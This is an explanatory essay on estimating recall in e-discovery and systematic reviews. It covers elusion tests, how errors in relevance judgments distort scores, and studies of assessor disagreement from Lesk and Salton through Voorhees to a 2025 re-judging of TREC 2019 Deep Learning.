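Lawyers who use technology-assisted review often check their recall with an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. A team has five million documents. Its reviewers read one million, mark 250,000 as responsive and reject 750,000. They leave the other four million unread because the software rated them unlikely to be responsive.

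The test then has three steps:

1. A checker reads a random sample of 2,000 unread documents and finds that 40 of them, or 2%, are responsive.
2. The team applies this percentage to all four million unread documents and estimates that it has missed 80,000.
3. It calculates recall = found / (found + estimated missed) = 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%.

A recall estimate based on an elusion sample can be wrong by chance. A sample of 2,399 documents became popular because it estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the resulting margin of error for recall can be several times larger.

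The STAIRS figures show how large the error in a recall estimate can be. Suppose a request has 150 relevant documents and the search has found 30, so recall is 20%. The other 120 are scattered among nearly 40,000 unread documents. A random sample of 385 unread documents, a common size, will contain none of the 120 almost a third of the time, and the team will then estimate recall at 100%. If the sample contains one, the estimate is about 22%, and if it contains two, about 13%. Blair drew a random sample from the whole STAIRS collection as a control and found no missed documents in it. An elusion test using that sample would have put the lawyers' recall at 100%.

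Repeating the test makes a lucky result more likely. Teams that fail often add the sampled documents to the software's training data, continue the review and test again until they pass. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this biases the result upwards, because the review is more likely to stop when a sample looks good by chance. In the STAIRS example, a team that passes only if its sample contains no relevant documents has about a one-in-three chance of passing. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about two in three, even if the review has not improved.

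Larger samples reduce these errors, but they don't correct the reviewers' mistakes. The elusion sample contains only unread documents, so it can't reveal responsive documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS continues its example with a check of the documents the team read. Of 500 rejected documents, 200 are responsive, which adds an estimated 300,000 missed documents. Of 500 documents marked responsive, only 450 are, so the estimated number of responsive documents found falls to 225,000. Recall is then 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%, about half the first estimate.

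The example assumes that the reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected, which is a high rate. If they had been wrong about 10%, recall would be 59%. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who generally want stricter checks on what defendants hand over. But large gaps do occur in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 review in which the team's own check put recall at 100%, while random sampling of the whole collection put it at 64%.

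A checker can also repeat the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reject a certain kind of document, the software learns to rank similar documents low, and many of them remain unread. Some will appear in the elusion sample, but a checker who understands the request as the reviewers did will reject them too, and the team will count them as correctly discarded.

Checkers may also have a reason to mark few documents relevant. Every responsive document in the sample lowers the recall estimate and may force the team to reopen the review. If the checker in the example had accepted 20 documents instead of 40, the estimate would have been 86% instead of 76%. Harbison and colleagues argue that this incentive leads checkers, consciously or not, to judge the sample more strictly than they judged documents in the review. Checkers also know that every document in the sample comes from the discard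 pile, whereas the STAIRS lawyers did not know which documents their searches had missed.

### Elusion tests in the Irish lawsuit

Harbison and colleagues ran two elusion tests for each of the ten categories that the Irish barristers reviewed with the commercial software. The pair who had done the review ran one test, and a different pair ran the other. For six categories, the researchers also had time to measure recall with a wider sample, drawn from both the documents the barristers had read and those they had not. The count of relevant documents included those that the barristers had mislabelled and those that only the competing software had found. The table shows the estimated recall of the reviews done with the commercial software.

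| Category | Wider sample | Elusion test, same pair | Elusion test, different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | not measured | 92% | 96% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | not measured | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 8 | not measured | 51% | 53% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| 10 | not measured | 89% | 15% |

When the same pair did the checking, the elusion test gave a higher recall than the wider sample in five of the six categories, and the average difference across all six was 13 percentage points. With a different pair, the average difference was still 11.5 points. Their results were also erratic, overstating recall by 50 points in category 7 but understating it by 19 in category 9. In category 10, one pair's test gave a recall of 89% and the other's gave 15% for the same review. Independent checkers are not tempted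 to approve their own work, but they have their own interpretation of the request.

Category 6 scored 98% and 100%, although Harbison and colleagues say its ambiguous criterion caused inconsistent decisions throughout the project. They think the checkers scored so high because the vague wording let them justify rejecting almost every document in the sample. This is plausible, but they had no wider sample for this category, so they can't rule out that recall really was high. In the ordinary review of category 6, the paired barristers had agreed on 92% of their shared documents, which doesn't suggest much confusion. However, this was the lowest agreement of the three categories that barristers graded on a four-point scale.

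The wider sample isn't a perfect reference either. People made those judgments too, Harbison and colleagues call the method flawed, and two of them had developed the competing software. But the wider sample includes mistakes that an elusion test leaves out by design. US courts have begun to require wider samples. According to ACEDS, judges in lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices rejected plans to rely on elusion samples alone. They ordered the defendants to sample the documents marked responsive, the rejected documents and the unread documents.

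### Missed studies in medical reviews

Medical reviewers also miss relevant material, even though they search by a fixed procedure and often screen in pairs. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of human screeners with otto-SR, a screening system built on language models. The human pairs had a sensitivity (the usual medical term for recall) of 81.7%, so they missed nearly one in five eligible studies. Otto-SR's sensitivity was 96.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible records.

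The reference for this comparison was the studies that the original reviewers had included after reading the full papers, out of 32,357 records in five reviews. The new screeners may have missed some of these studies through carelessness and rejected others because they interpreted the criteria differently. The sensitivity figure doesn't distinguish between these causes. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reported a similar result on its balanced set of 800 records, where the best human sensitivity was 77.5%.

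These figures show what screeners miss when someone else has already identified the eligible studies. The otto-SR researchers also ran their system on 146,276 records for twelve published Cochrane reviews to look for studies that the original authors had missed. Two people checked every discrepancy. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review.

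A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* counts 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The researchers updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the 50 additional studies may not have existed at the time of the first search. The median of two is therefore better evidence of human error. The researchers also recalculated the reviews' main results using the studies otto-SR selected and the data it extracted, after two people had checked both. Two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

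## What errors in the answer key do to a score

Assessors miss relevant documents and accept irrelevant ones. When their decisions become an answer key, both kinds of mistake affect every score calculated from it. Suppose one assessor judges a collection of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. The assessor recognises 70% of the relevant documents and wrongly marks 1% of the others as relevant. The resulting key lists 700 relevant documents and 990 irrelevant ones, so most of its 1,690 entries are wrong.

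A perfect system would return exactly the 1,000 relevant documents. Only 700 of them are in the key, so its measured recall is 700 out of 1,690, or 41%, and its measured precision is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. A system that copied the assessor's list would score 100% on both measures, despite missing 300 relevant documents and returning 990 irrelevant ones.

If the assessor wrongly accepts only 0.1% of the irrelevant documents, the key contains 99 wrong entries instead of 990 and lists 799 documents in total. The perfect system's measured recall rises to 88%, but its measured precision stays at 70% because the assessor still misses 300 relevant documents.

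The assessor's wrong acceptances lower the system's measured recall, and the assessor's omissions lower its measured precision. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), a report on a retrieval test with 17 topics, gives the general rule that the precision of one list measured against another equals the recall of the second measured against the first. A perfect system's measured recall is therefore the assessor's precision, and its measured precision is the assessor's recall.

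### Why small error rates matter when relevance is rare

The assessor is wrong about 30% of the relevant documents and only 1% of the irrelevant ones. But there are 99 times as many irrelevant documents, so the assessor makes more than three times as many mistakes on them. The table shows the recall a perfect system would score at other levels of prevalence if the assessor still recognises 70% of the relevant documents.

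| Prevalence | Assessor wrongly accepts 1% | Assessor wrongly accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 41% |

The same problem affects medical tests. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated a diagnostic model that was never wrong and scored it against faulty labels for 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. When the labels marked every sick patient as sick, but also 10% of the healthy ones, the model's measured sensitivity was about 53%, because only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labeled sick actually were. (The paper's abstract links the 53% to labels that were wrong about 5% of healthy patients, but the results section and the arithmetic both support 10%.) When 90% of patients had the disease, labels that missed sick patients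 lowered the model's score on healthy ones.

Pooling limits this damage because assessors never see most of the irrelevant documents. Suppose the assessor in the example reads only a pool of 5,000 documents, including 950 of the relevant ones. At the original error rates, the key would contain 665 relevant documents and about 40 irrelevant ones, and a perfect system's recall would be 94%. But irrelevant documents reach a pool because they resemble relevant ones, so assessors probably accept more of them by mistake. If the assessor wrongly accepted 10% of the irrelevant documents in the pool, the perfect system's recall would fall to 62%.

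Assessors who read a random sample of the whole collection have no such protection. On four topics in TREC's 2009 legal exercise, the best systems' recall rose from under 20% to about 80% after the organisers corrected the key. Cormack and Grossman (2017) argue in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that ordinary error rates are enough to explain this rise. Keys written by language models may be especially vulnerable. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, found that the models were biased towards "relevant" and concluded that the models' keys were inadequate for comparing systems by precision or recall in the first ten results.

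### The general formulas

Let *p* be prevalence, *t* the assessor's true-positive rate (the share of relevant documents marked relevant) and *f* the assessor's false-positive rate (the share of irrelevant documents marked relevant). The share of the key's entries that really are relevant is:

K = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A perfect system's measured recall is K, and its measured precision is *t*. For an imperfect system, let *r* be its true recall, *g* its false-positive rate and *q* its true precision. If its errors are independent of the assessor's, then on average:

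measured recall = K·r + (1 − K)·g

measured precision = q·t + (1 − q)·f

The recall formula has two parts because the key contains both relevant and irrelevant entries. The system finds a share *r* of the relevant entries and, by accident, a share *g* of the irrelevant ones. The precision formula splits the system's output into relevant and irrelevant items in the same way.

A system that finds 800 of the 1,000 relevant documents and wrongly returns 99 others has a true recall of 80% and a true precision of 89%. Against the original key, where K is 41%, its measured recall is 33% and its measured precision is 62%. Dividing the measured recall by K would roughly recover the true recall, but outside an invented example like this one, nobody knows K without re-judging part of the key.

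Voorhees measured TREC assessors against one another and described 65% recall at 65% precision as a practical upper bound for retrieval systems. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* explains that this is about what one expert would score against a second expert's judgments. In the running example, if two assessors each recognise 70% of the relevant documents and wrongly accept 0.1% of the others, the formulas give each of them 61% recall and 61% precision against the other. A perfect system scores 88% recall and 70% precision against either of them. The assessors score lower because both assessors' mistakes count against them, while only the key's mistakes count against a perfect system. So 65% fairly describes how well people reproduce each other's judgments, but a system can exceed it.

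### When the system and the assessor make the same mistakes

The system's errors are independent of the assessor's if the system is no more likely to miss a relevant document when the assessor missed it, and no more likely to return an irrelevant one when the assessor accepted it. Real errors are often not independent, because some documents are hard for everyone and technology-assisted review learns from a reviewer's decisions, including the wrong ones. The next table compares three systems with the original key of 1,690 documents.

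| System | Documents returned | True recall | True precision | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 70% |
| Repeats half of the assessor's mistakes | 1,345 | 85% | 63% | 71% | 89% |
| Repeats all of the assessor's mistakes | 1,690 | 70% | 41% | 100% | 100% |

Errors in an answer key can rank systems in exactly the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for accuracy on yes-or-no decisions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose several systems are right wherever the judge who wrote the key is right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they correct. The more mistakes a system corrects, the lower it scores against that key.

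*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulates both independent and shared errors. In one example, a classifier that correctly recognises 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones is scored against a reference that mislabels 10% of each. When 10% of cases are positive, the classifier's measured recall is 50% if its errors are independent of the reference's, and 94% if it repeats all the reference's mistakes. In another, a classifier no better than a coin toss is scored against a reference with 30% error. If the classifier repeats all the reference's mistakes and half the cases are positive, its measured recall and precision are both 80%.

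A model that shares the labels' mistakes can still score below its true value. Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated a model that correctly classified 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, again at 10% prevalence. When the labels were wrong about more than 5% of healthy patients, the model's measured sensitivity was below 95% even if its errors matched the labels' errors as closely as possible. This happened because the labels contained more false positives than the model could match.

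A very high score can therefore be a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and warns that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. The estimate rests on 197 clips checked by one listener, and the best model scored only 86%, so the problem has not yet arisen there. It may already have arisen in document review, where Cormack and Grossman point out that earlier tests of their own software used the same judgments to train it and to score it. They thought the results might be "too good to be true", and such a test also gave the software no chance to improve on the reviewer.

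### Soboroff's ceiling argument

Soboroff argues that the answer key limits what anyone can measure because retrieving documents and judging them are the same task. Both produce predictions of relevance, although the assessor's are usually better informed. A researcher could swap the two sets of predictions and measure the assessor's "effectiveness" against the system's output, so the assessor's set counts as the truth only because the researcher chooses to treat it that way.

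Soboroff then proves that no ranking can score higher than the key. Standard measures give the maximum score to the ideal ranking, which places every document the key lists as relevant ahead of all others. Relevant documents the key leaves out can't raise a system's score, and they lower it if they displace documents the key lists. A system can beat the assessor only by departing from the key, so Soboroff concludes that "super-human" results on benchmark datasets are measurement error.

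The proof is sound, but its conclusion is nearly true by definition, because no score can exceed the maximum. His more important claim is that the evaluation can't distinguish a system that is better than the assessor from one that is worse, which is also correct for a score against one fixed key. In the running example, a poor system could return 290 relevant documents, 410 of the 990 irrelevant documents in the key, and 300 other irrelevant documents. The key would contain 700 of these 1,000 documents, so the system would score 41% recall and 70% precision, the same as the perfect system. Its true recall and precision are both 29%.

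Soboroff allows some exceptions. A language model can beat people in a standardised exam because the people taking it did not write the answers. A key can also measure systems that have less information than whoever or whatever produced it, as when the key combines the output of many systems. He says the first exception does not normally apply to search evaluations, because they compare systems only with the key and not with a second person who tries to reproduce it.

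### What further judgments can reveal

Researchers can add that second person. Suppose a second assessor judges all 100,000 documents independently, with the same error rates as the first. Against the first assessor's key, the second scores 30% on both recall and precision, while the perfect system scores 41% on recall and 70% on precision. All four figures are far below true performance, but they correctly show that the system is better than the second assessor. Since the two assessors have the same error rates, the system is also better than the first.

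Cormack and Grossman made this kind of comparison with real judgments from the fourth TREC. They simulated continuous active learning on 49 topics, with each of the two later assessors in turn acting as the reviewer, and used the topic author's judgments as the key. If the later assessors had read the whole collection, their average recall would have been 57% and their precision 69%. When software selected the documents and the other later assessor decided cases where the software's and reviewer's judgments differed, recall was 64% and precision 82%, and the reviewers read about 4% as many documents. Without the other assessor, precision was 81% but recall only 55%, so the improvement in recall depended on the second person's judgments.

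This comparison is fair only if the system and the second person are equally independent of whoever wrote the key. The system that copies the first assessor has the same true recall and precision as the second assessor, 70% and 41%. When scored with the first assessor's key, however, the system gets 100% on both measures and the second assessor gets 30%. Software trained on the key-writer's judgments could therefore appear better than people when it has only learned one person's habits.

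Researchers can also have a second assessor judge the documents on which the system and the key disagree, without saying which of the two selected each document. The perfect system and the key disagree on 1,290 documents: 300 that only the system returned and 990 that only the key lists. A second assessor who is no more accurate than the first would accept about 210 of the 300 and reject about 980 of the 990, supporting the system in 92% of the disagreements. But if the second assessor repeated half of the first one's mistakes and judged the other documents afresh, support for the system would fall to 46%. Two assessors who misunderstood the same briefing could share mistakes in this way and make the better system look worse.

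With several imperfect annotators, it is sometimes possible to prove that a system is better than the average person without any perfect key. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, do this in three steps:

1. They set an upper limit on human accuracy. If one annotator's being right does not make another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement. With many annotators who agree on 80% of cases, the limit is about 89%.
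2. They set a lower limit on the system's accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined answer. This requires that where the combined answer is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
3. They compare the two limits. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

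Five annotators classified each of 10,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other. The human limit on these pairs was 90.4%, and a system from 2020 agreed with the annotators' combined answers 91.9% of the time. Both assumptions also held in a test with 100 images of coloured shapes, where the researchers knew the right answers.

This result disproves the broad version of the ceiling argument, but the method transfers poorly to document review. A system that shares the annotators' mistakes can violate the second assumption. Accuracy is also a bad measure when relevance is rare. Two assessors with the error rates in the running example agree on 97.6% of documents, which limits their accuracy to 98.8%, while a system that returned nothing would be correct on 99%. If there were enough assessors to make their majority vote reliable, the method would certify this useless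 system as better than a person.

Another approach is to correct a cheap key with a few expert judgments. Dorner and colleagues describe a method that scores the system against the cheap key on many cases, uses a small sample to measure how far that key's score differs from the experts', and adds the difference. This removes the bias but saves little work. They prove that if the cheap judge, whether a person or a language model, is no more accurate than the system, the method can reduce the number of expert judgments needed by at most half, however many cheap judgments there are. The proof also assumes that the expert judgments are correct, which researchers cannot take for granted about relevance.

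Medical researchers can sometimes wait for an outcome instead of relying on judgments. CAP Today reports that Dr. Parikh studied new tests for kidney injury. A new test could not appear more accurate than the existing creatinine test when creatinine was the standard, because any injury that only the new test detected counted as a false positive. Parikh's team therefore followed patients whose creatinine results were normal but whose new tests suggested an injury, to see how they fared in the years after heart surgery. Document review rarely has such a clear outcome, though a lawyer may learn later which documents mattered at trial.

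### Is relevance a fact or a judgment?

The running example assumes that 1,000 documents are relevant whatever anyone thinks of them. Cormack and Grossman make the same assumption. In their model, each document is relevant or not "in its own right", and an assessor's decision is evidence of this hidden fact, as a test result is evidence of a disease. They present this as a better model than treating assessors as infallible, and they also call relevance "amorphous", so they may not believe it literally. If relevance is a hidden fact, a system is better than a human when it makes fewer errors about that fact.

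Another view is that somebody's judgment makes a document relevant. *Semantic Arabic Information Retrieval Framework* (2015) calls the user's judgment the ultimate criterion, because the purpose of a search is to satisfy the user. If the assessor in the example is the user, then the 990 documents are not mistakes, because the user wants them. The "perfect" system has applied somebody else's standard, and its 41% recall is correct because it found only 41% of what the user wanted. No system can then judge relevance better than the user, but a system can still predict what the user will accept better than other people can.

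Soboroff's argument relies both on there being a right answer beyond the answer key and on there being none. He describes a system that correctly ranks a document the assessor got wrong, which assumes that a right answer exists. But he also writes that there are "no absolutely correct answers" outside the artificial conditions of such a test. If there is no right answer beyond the key, the ceiling on scores doesn't hide any better performance. If there is one, other evidence can help to establish it, so evaluation doesn't have to rely on one key.

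People change their minds about relevance, so it is hard to hold that relevance is whatever a person decides at the moment. If it were, no decision could be wrong. The archivist who had re-judged his own decisions later read 901 emails a third time because his first two readings had disagreed. He tended to side with whichever earlier decision was "not relevant", and he called the review challenging.

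More plausibly, relevance depends on what the person would decide after reading carefully with the necessary information. People can then be mistaken about relevance even though it still depends on their purpose. A lawyer who marks "rip it to shreds" as evidence of document destruction has made a mistake on either view, because the lawyer would withdraw the decision on a second look. The views differ when two careful people still disagree. One of them must be wrong if relevance is a hidden fact, but if it depends on considered judgment, both may be right about their own needs, and an evaluation has to specify whose need counts.

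The hidden-fact view probably suits some criteria better than others. Whether a medical trial assigned its patients at random is a question of fact, even if the paper describes it badly, but an email's relation to "any matter in question" in a lawsuit depends much more on who is asking and why. Even there, a system could predict a person's considered judgment better than that person's hurried first reading does. Researchers can test this by asking the same person to judge the disputed documents again, without showing them their first decision or the system's.

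## Whether disagreement changes the ranking of systems

Wrong scores can still show which of two search methods is better if the errors affect both methods about equally. Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested this condition in 1968 with 1,268 abstracts, 48 queries and two sets of relevance judgments, one from the people who wrote the queries and one from subject experts. The overlap between the two sets was only about 0.30, but three versions of their search engine ranked in the same order with either set. The assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the engine's lists, while the scores depended mainly on documents near the top. Cyril Cleverdon found much the same with the Cranfield collection.

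Comparing three versions of one engine is a small test. Nearly thirty years later, *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (Harter, 1996) still described the effect of varying judgments on measured performance as "almost completely unstudied".

### Voorhees's experiment

Voorhees (1998) reported a much larger test at a conference, and Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, described it again in a journal. She used the results that research groups had submitted to the fourth TREC, and proceeded in four steps:

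1. For each of 48 topics, she collected judgments from the assessor who had written the topic and from two others. Fourteen assessors did this work, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from her talk, and some judged more topics than others.
2. She made alternative answer keys by picking one of the three assessors for each topic. This gives 3⁴⁸ possible keys, or about 80 billion trillion. A page of student notes on the article, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), puts her random sample at 100,000. That is a tiny fraction, but the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size, not on the share of the whole that it covers.
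3. She scored every system against every key and ranked the systems each time.
4. She measured how similar the rankings were.

She scored the systems by mean average precision. Voorhees and Harman, in *Overview of the Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)*, define a system's average precision on one topic as the mean of its precision at the rank of each relevant document, with zero for any it misses. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system ranks one first and another fourth but misses the other. Precision is 1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Mean average precision is the average of these figures over all topics.

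To compare two rankings, she used Kendall's tau, which considers the systems in pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose five systems rank P, Q, R, S, T under one key and Q, P, R, T, S under another. Of the ten pairs of systems, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two (P and Q, S and T) are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

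The average tau between rankings in Voorhees's experiment was 0.938, according to the NIST slide *Consistency*. At that level, two keys disagree about the order of roughly three pairs of systems in a hundred. The assessors' judgments had low overlap, with the other two assessors overlapping with the topic's author at 0.42 and 0.49. Voorhees also built one key from the documents that any of the three assessors had accepted and another from those that all three had accepted. The rankings remained similar with these keys, and with other topics, measures and kinds of assessor.

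For comparison, Voorhees and Harman ranked the automatic systems in the seventh TREC by eight measures, using the same judgments throughout. The tau between mean average precision and precision in the first ten results was 0.79, and no pair of measures reached 0.93. The comparison is rough because the systems were different, but it suggests that the choice of measure can affect a ranking more than the choice of assessor.

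Two features of the experiment probably raised tau somewhat, though neither seems likely to account for most of the stability. Two randomly mixed keys use the same assessor on about a third of the topics, so they partly repeat each other. The second assessors also read only a sample of the documents that the author had called irrelevant, so the keys could not differ on the rest.

### The 65% ceiling

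Voorhees used the same data to estimate a "practical upper bound" of 65% precision at 65% recall, which is about how well one assessor reproduces another's judgments. NIST's *What is going on here?* attributes a "ceiling effect" to inconsistent judgments and cites her figure.

The 65% ceiling is another way of expressing overlap. If two assessors each accept 100 documents and share 65 of them, together they accept 135 different documents, and their overlap is 65/135, or 0.48. The later estimates for the whole pool, 0.295 and 0.350, would put the ceiling at about 46% to 52% if both assessors accepted the same number of documents. The ceiling therefore depends on which documents the second assessor read and, like any absolute score, on who the assessors are.

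As shown earlier, a system that makes fewer mistakes than either assessor can score above their level of agreement. Cormack and Grossman accept that assessors are more or less interchangeable when researchers compare ordinary search systems. They object when a review aims to find nearly every relevant document, because at high recall and precision a test mostly measures whether a system reproduces the errors in the answer key.

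### When averaging works and when it fails

An assessor who is strict about everything tends to lower every system's score, which has little effect on the ranking. Other disagreements help one system on one topic and another on the next, and tend to cancel out over many topics.

Suppose system X would beat system Y by 5 points if every possible assessor judged every topic. On a single topic, the choice of assessor typically shifts the gap by 15 points in either direction. Over 50 topics, the typical error in the average gap is 15/√50, or about 2 points. The table shows how often Y would wrongly come out ahead if the shifts followed a bell curve and were independent from topic to topic.

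| Topics | X is better by 5 points | X is better by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 44% |
| 50 | 1% | 32% |
| 500 | almost never | 7% |

With few topics, one unusual assessor can decide the result. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2023) describe a test of searching foreign-language news with English queries. They write that researchers generally want at least forty topics for a fair comparison. An additional assessor re-judged eight of the test's topics in Persian. Of the 90 documents that the official judgments rated at least "somewhat valuable", the additional assessor gave such a rating to only 11. A comparison of two systems on those eight topics would therefore depend largely on which assessor judged the documents.

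Even 50 topics can't reliably separate systems that are one point apart, and the best systems are often that close. Tau can be high even when the order of the top systems is unreliable, because it counts every pair equally, including the many easy pairs of a good system and a bad one. Forty systems form 780 pairs. If a second key reversed the order of the top five and changed nothing else, only ten pairs would change and tau would still be 0.974, even though the two keys would rank different systems first.

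Adding topics also doesn't help if the assessors' errors favour the same system on topic after topic. If system X is better by 2 points but the answer key's errors favour system Y by 3 points on average, Y will win by about 1 point, and a larger test will only make the wrong result look more certain. This can happen when the key's author and a system share habits, which is a particular worry now that researchers use tau to validate answer keys written by language models.

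Different kinds of assessor can also produce different rankings. Bailey and colleagues (2008) compared topic experts who knew the collection well, other topic experts, and non-expert test participants. The two expert groups ranked the systems similarly, but the non-experts ranked them differently from the first group. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) cites this work against the common view that disagreement hardly matters. It also cites Carterette and Soboroff (2010), who described assessor types such as the lazy and the pessimistic, and found that disagreement affected comparisons made with graded judgments. Voorhees's result therefore applies to assessors who are about equally competent and careful, and doesn't justify replacing them with less competent or less careful ones.

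A stable ranking doesn't support a claim such as "90% recall", because every system's score can change while their order stays the same. Soboroff notes that with many sets of judgments, researchers could estimate a confidence interval instead of treating one set as certainly true, but most tests have only one set.

### The 2019 test, judged again

Voorhees tested the systems of the 1990s, most of which matched words. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated her experiment with modern neural systems. It used the passage task from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 questions from the Bing search engine's logs and about 8.8 million short passages. The questions have no description or narrative. The official assessors had graded each passage as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or not relevant.

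Parry and colleagues thought that such bare questions and fine grades might make rankings less stable. But the older test's topics, from the fourth TREC, were also bare. They were single sentences, averaging 16 words, with no statement of what counted as relevant.

Eight academics who work on information retrieval supplied the new judgments, two for each question. They read every passage that the official assessors had graded "related" or better, and a sample of the rest, about 1,125 passages each. They knew that others had already judged the passages but did not see the grades.

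The annotators also wrote down what they thought each question meant. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms, and rejected nearly all the passages because they did not name specific types. Their grades agreed with the official ones little more than would be expected by chance.

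Across all questions, the overlap between the official and new judgments was about 0.15. This is much lower than Voorhees's figures, largely because judgments counted as overlapping only if they gave the same grade on a four-point scale. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, close to Voorhees's figures. The new annotators agreed with each other much more, at 0.71 to 0.89 on the two-point scale. They were all retrieval researchers working under the same conditions, which may have given them a standard that the official assessors did not share.

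Parry and colleagues scored the systems with nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain in the first ten results. Each result scores its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a passage in first place counts in full, one in third place counts half, and one in tenth place counts 29%. nDCG@10 is the total for the first ten results divided by the highest total any ordering could get. Suppose a question has only two useful passages, with grades of 3 and 2. A system that puts the grade 2 passage first and the grade 3 passage second gets 2 + 3 × 0.63 = 3.89. The ideal order gets 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26, so the system's nDCG@10 is 0.91.

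The ranking of systems was nearly as stable as in the 1990s. With keys that mixed official and new judgments, as in Voorhees's method, the average tau with the official ranking was 0.897. With keys that used only the new judgments, it was 0.879, which means that about six pairs of systems in a hundred changed order. The second figure is the better test because its keys contain no official judgments.

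Those changes were concentrated among certain systems. For each pair, Parry and colleagues calculated the swap probability, the share of 10,000 mixed keys that put the pair in its less common order. It is 0 if the same system always wins and 0.5 if each wins half the time. Some pairs swapped often despite a large gap in scores, which should make swaps rare. In these pairs, one system was typically built on a large language model and the other on a smaller neural network.

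Word-matching systems mostly kept their ranks under the new judgments. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder passages found by BM25, a standard word-matching formula, dropped significantly, and theirs was the clearest fall. GPT-4o systems were steadier when they reordered passages found by ColBERT, a neural system. RankZephyr, an open language model trained to reorder search results, often rose.

### Humans scored as search systems

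Parry and colleagues then scored the new annotators as if they were retrieval systems, sorting the passages by the annotators' grades and comparing the resulting lists with the official judgments. Averaging the two annotators' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, using the higher grade gave 0.79, and using the lower gave 0.76. The leading systems at the time scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues therefore propose 0.81 as a reasonable upper bound, and suspect that a system scoring above it may be overfitted to the official assessors' opinions. They knew of no system that had passed it.

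This bound is no firmer than Voorhees's 65%. It estimates how well two other people can jointly predict the official grades, and averaging two annotators' grades already scores higher than either method of picking a single grade. A panel of five, or a system that had learned how most people read a question, might well score higher still. The margin of error on the 0.81 is about ±0.05, which is larger than the gap between that score and those of the leading systems.

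The annotators also had an easier task. They graded a prepared selection that included every passage the official assessors had found at all relevant, while the systems had to find those passages among 8.8 million. This probably explains some of the difference in recall within the first hundred places, which was 86% for the annotators' averaged grades and 67% for the best systems. The annotators and the best systems performed equally well only at the top of the list.

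### Whether test collections expire

Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire even if nobody cheats. Researchers keep the methods that score well on a popular test and discard the rest. They also train new models to imitate the output of older ones that did well on it. Over several years, the field's methods could become tuned to one group of assessors' interpretation of 43 questions. The 2019 test is popular, with 32 papers at two conferences citing it in 2024.

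They give good evidence that this test can no longer show which of the best systems is better at choosing the first ten results. The scores are too close together, and the order of the top systems depends too much on who made the judgments. Part of the problem is that 43 questions are too few to separate such similar systems, which would have been true even if nobody had used the test before.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker. If the leading systems had learned the official assessors' preferences, they should generally do worse under new judgments, but RankZephyr was among the leaders and often did better. The fall of the GPT-4o systems depended on which system had found the passages. Parry and colleagues think the likely cause is that the order in which these models receive passages influences them, which would be a weakness on any test. They also did not check whether newer systems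 lose more than older ones, as we would expect if overfitting were gradual.

A test should also be called expired only for a particular purpose. The 2019 test still separates weak systems from strong ones, and systems still have plenty of room to improve their recall on it. NIST already discourages researchers from using the 2021 Deep Learning collection because its judgments are too incomplete, not because researchers have overused it.

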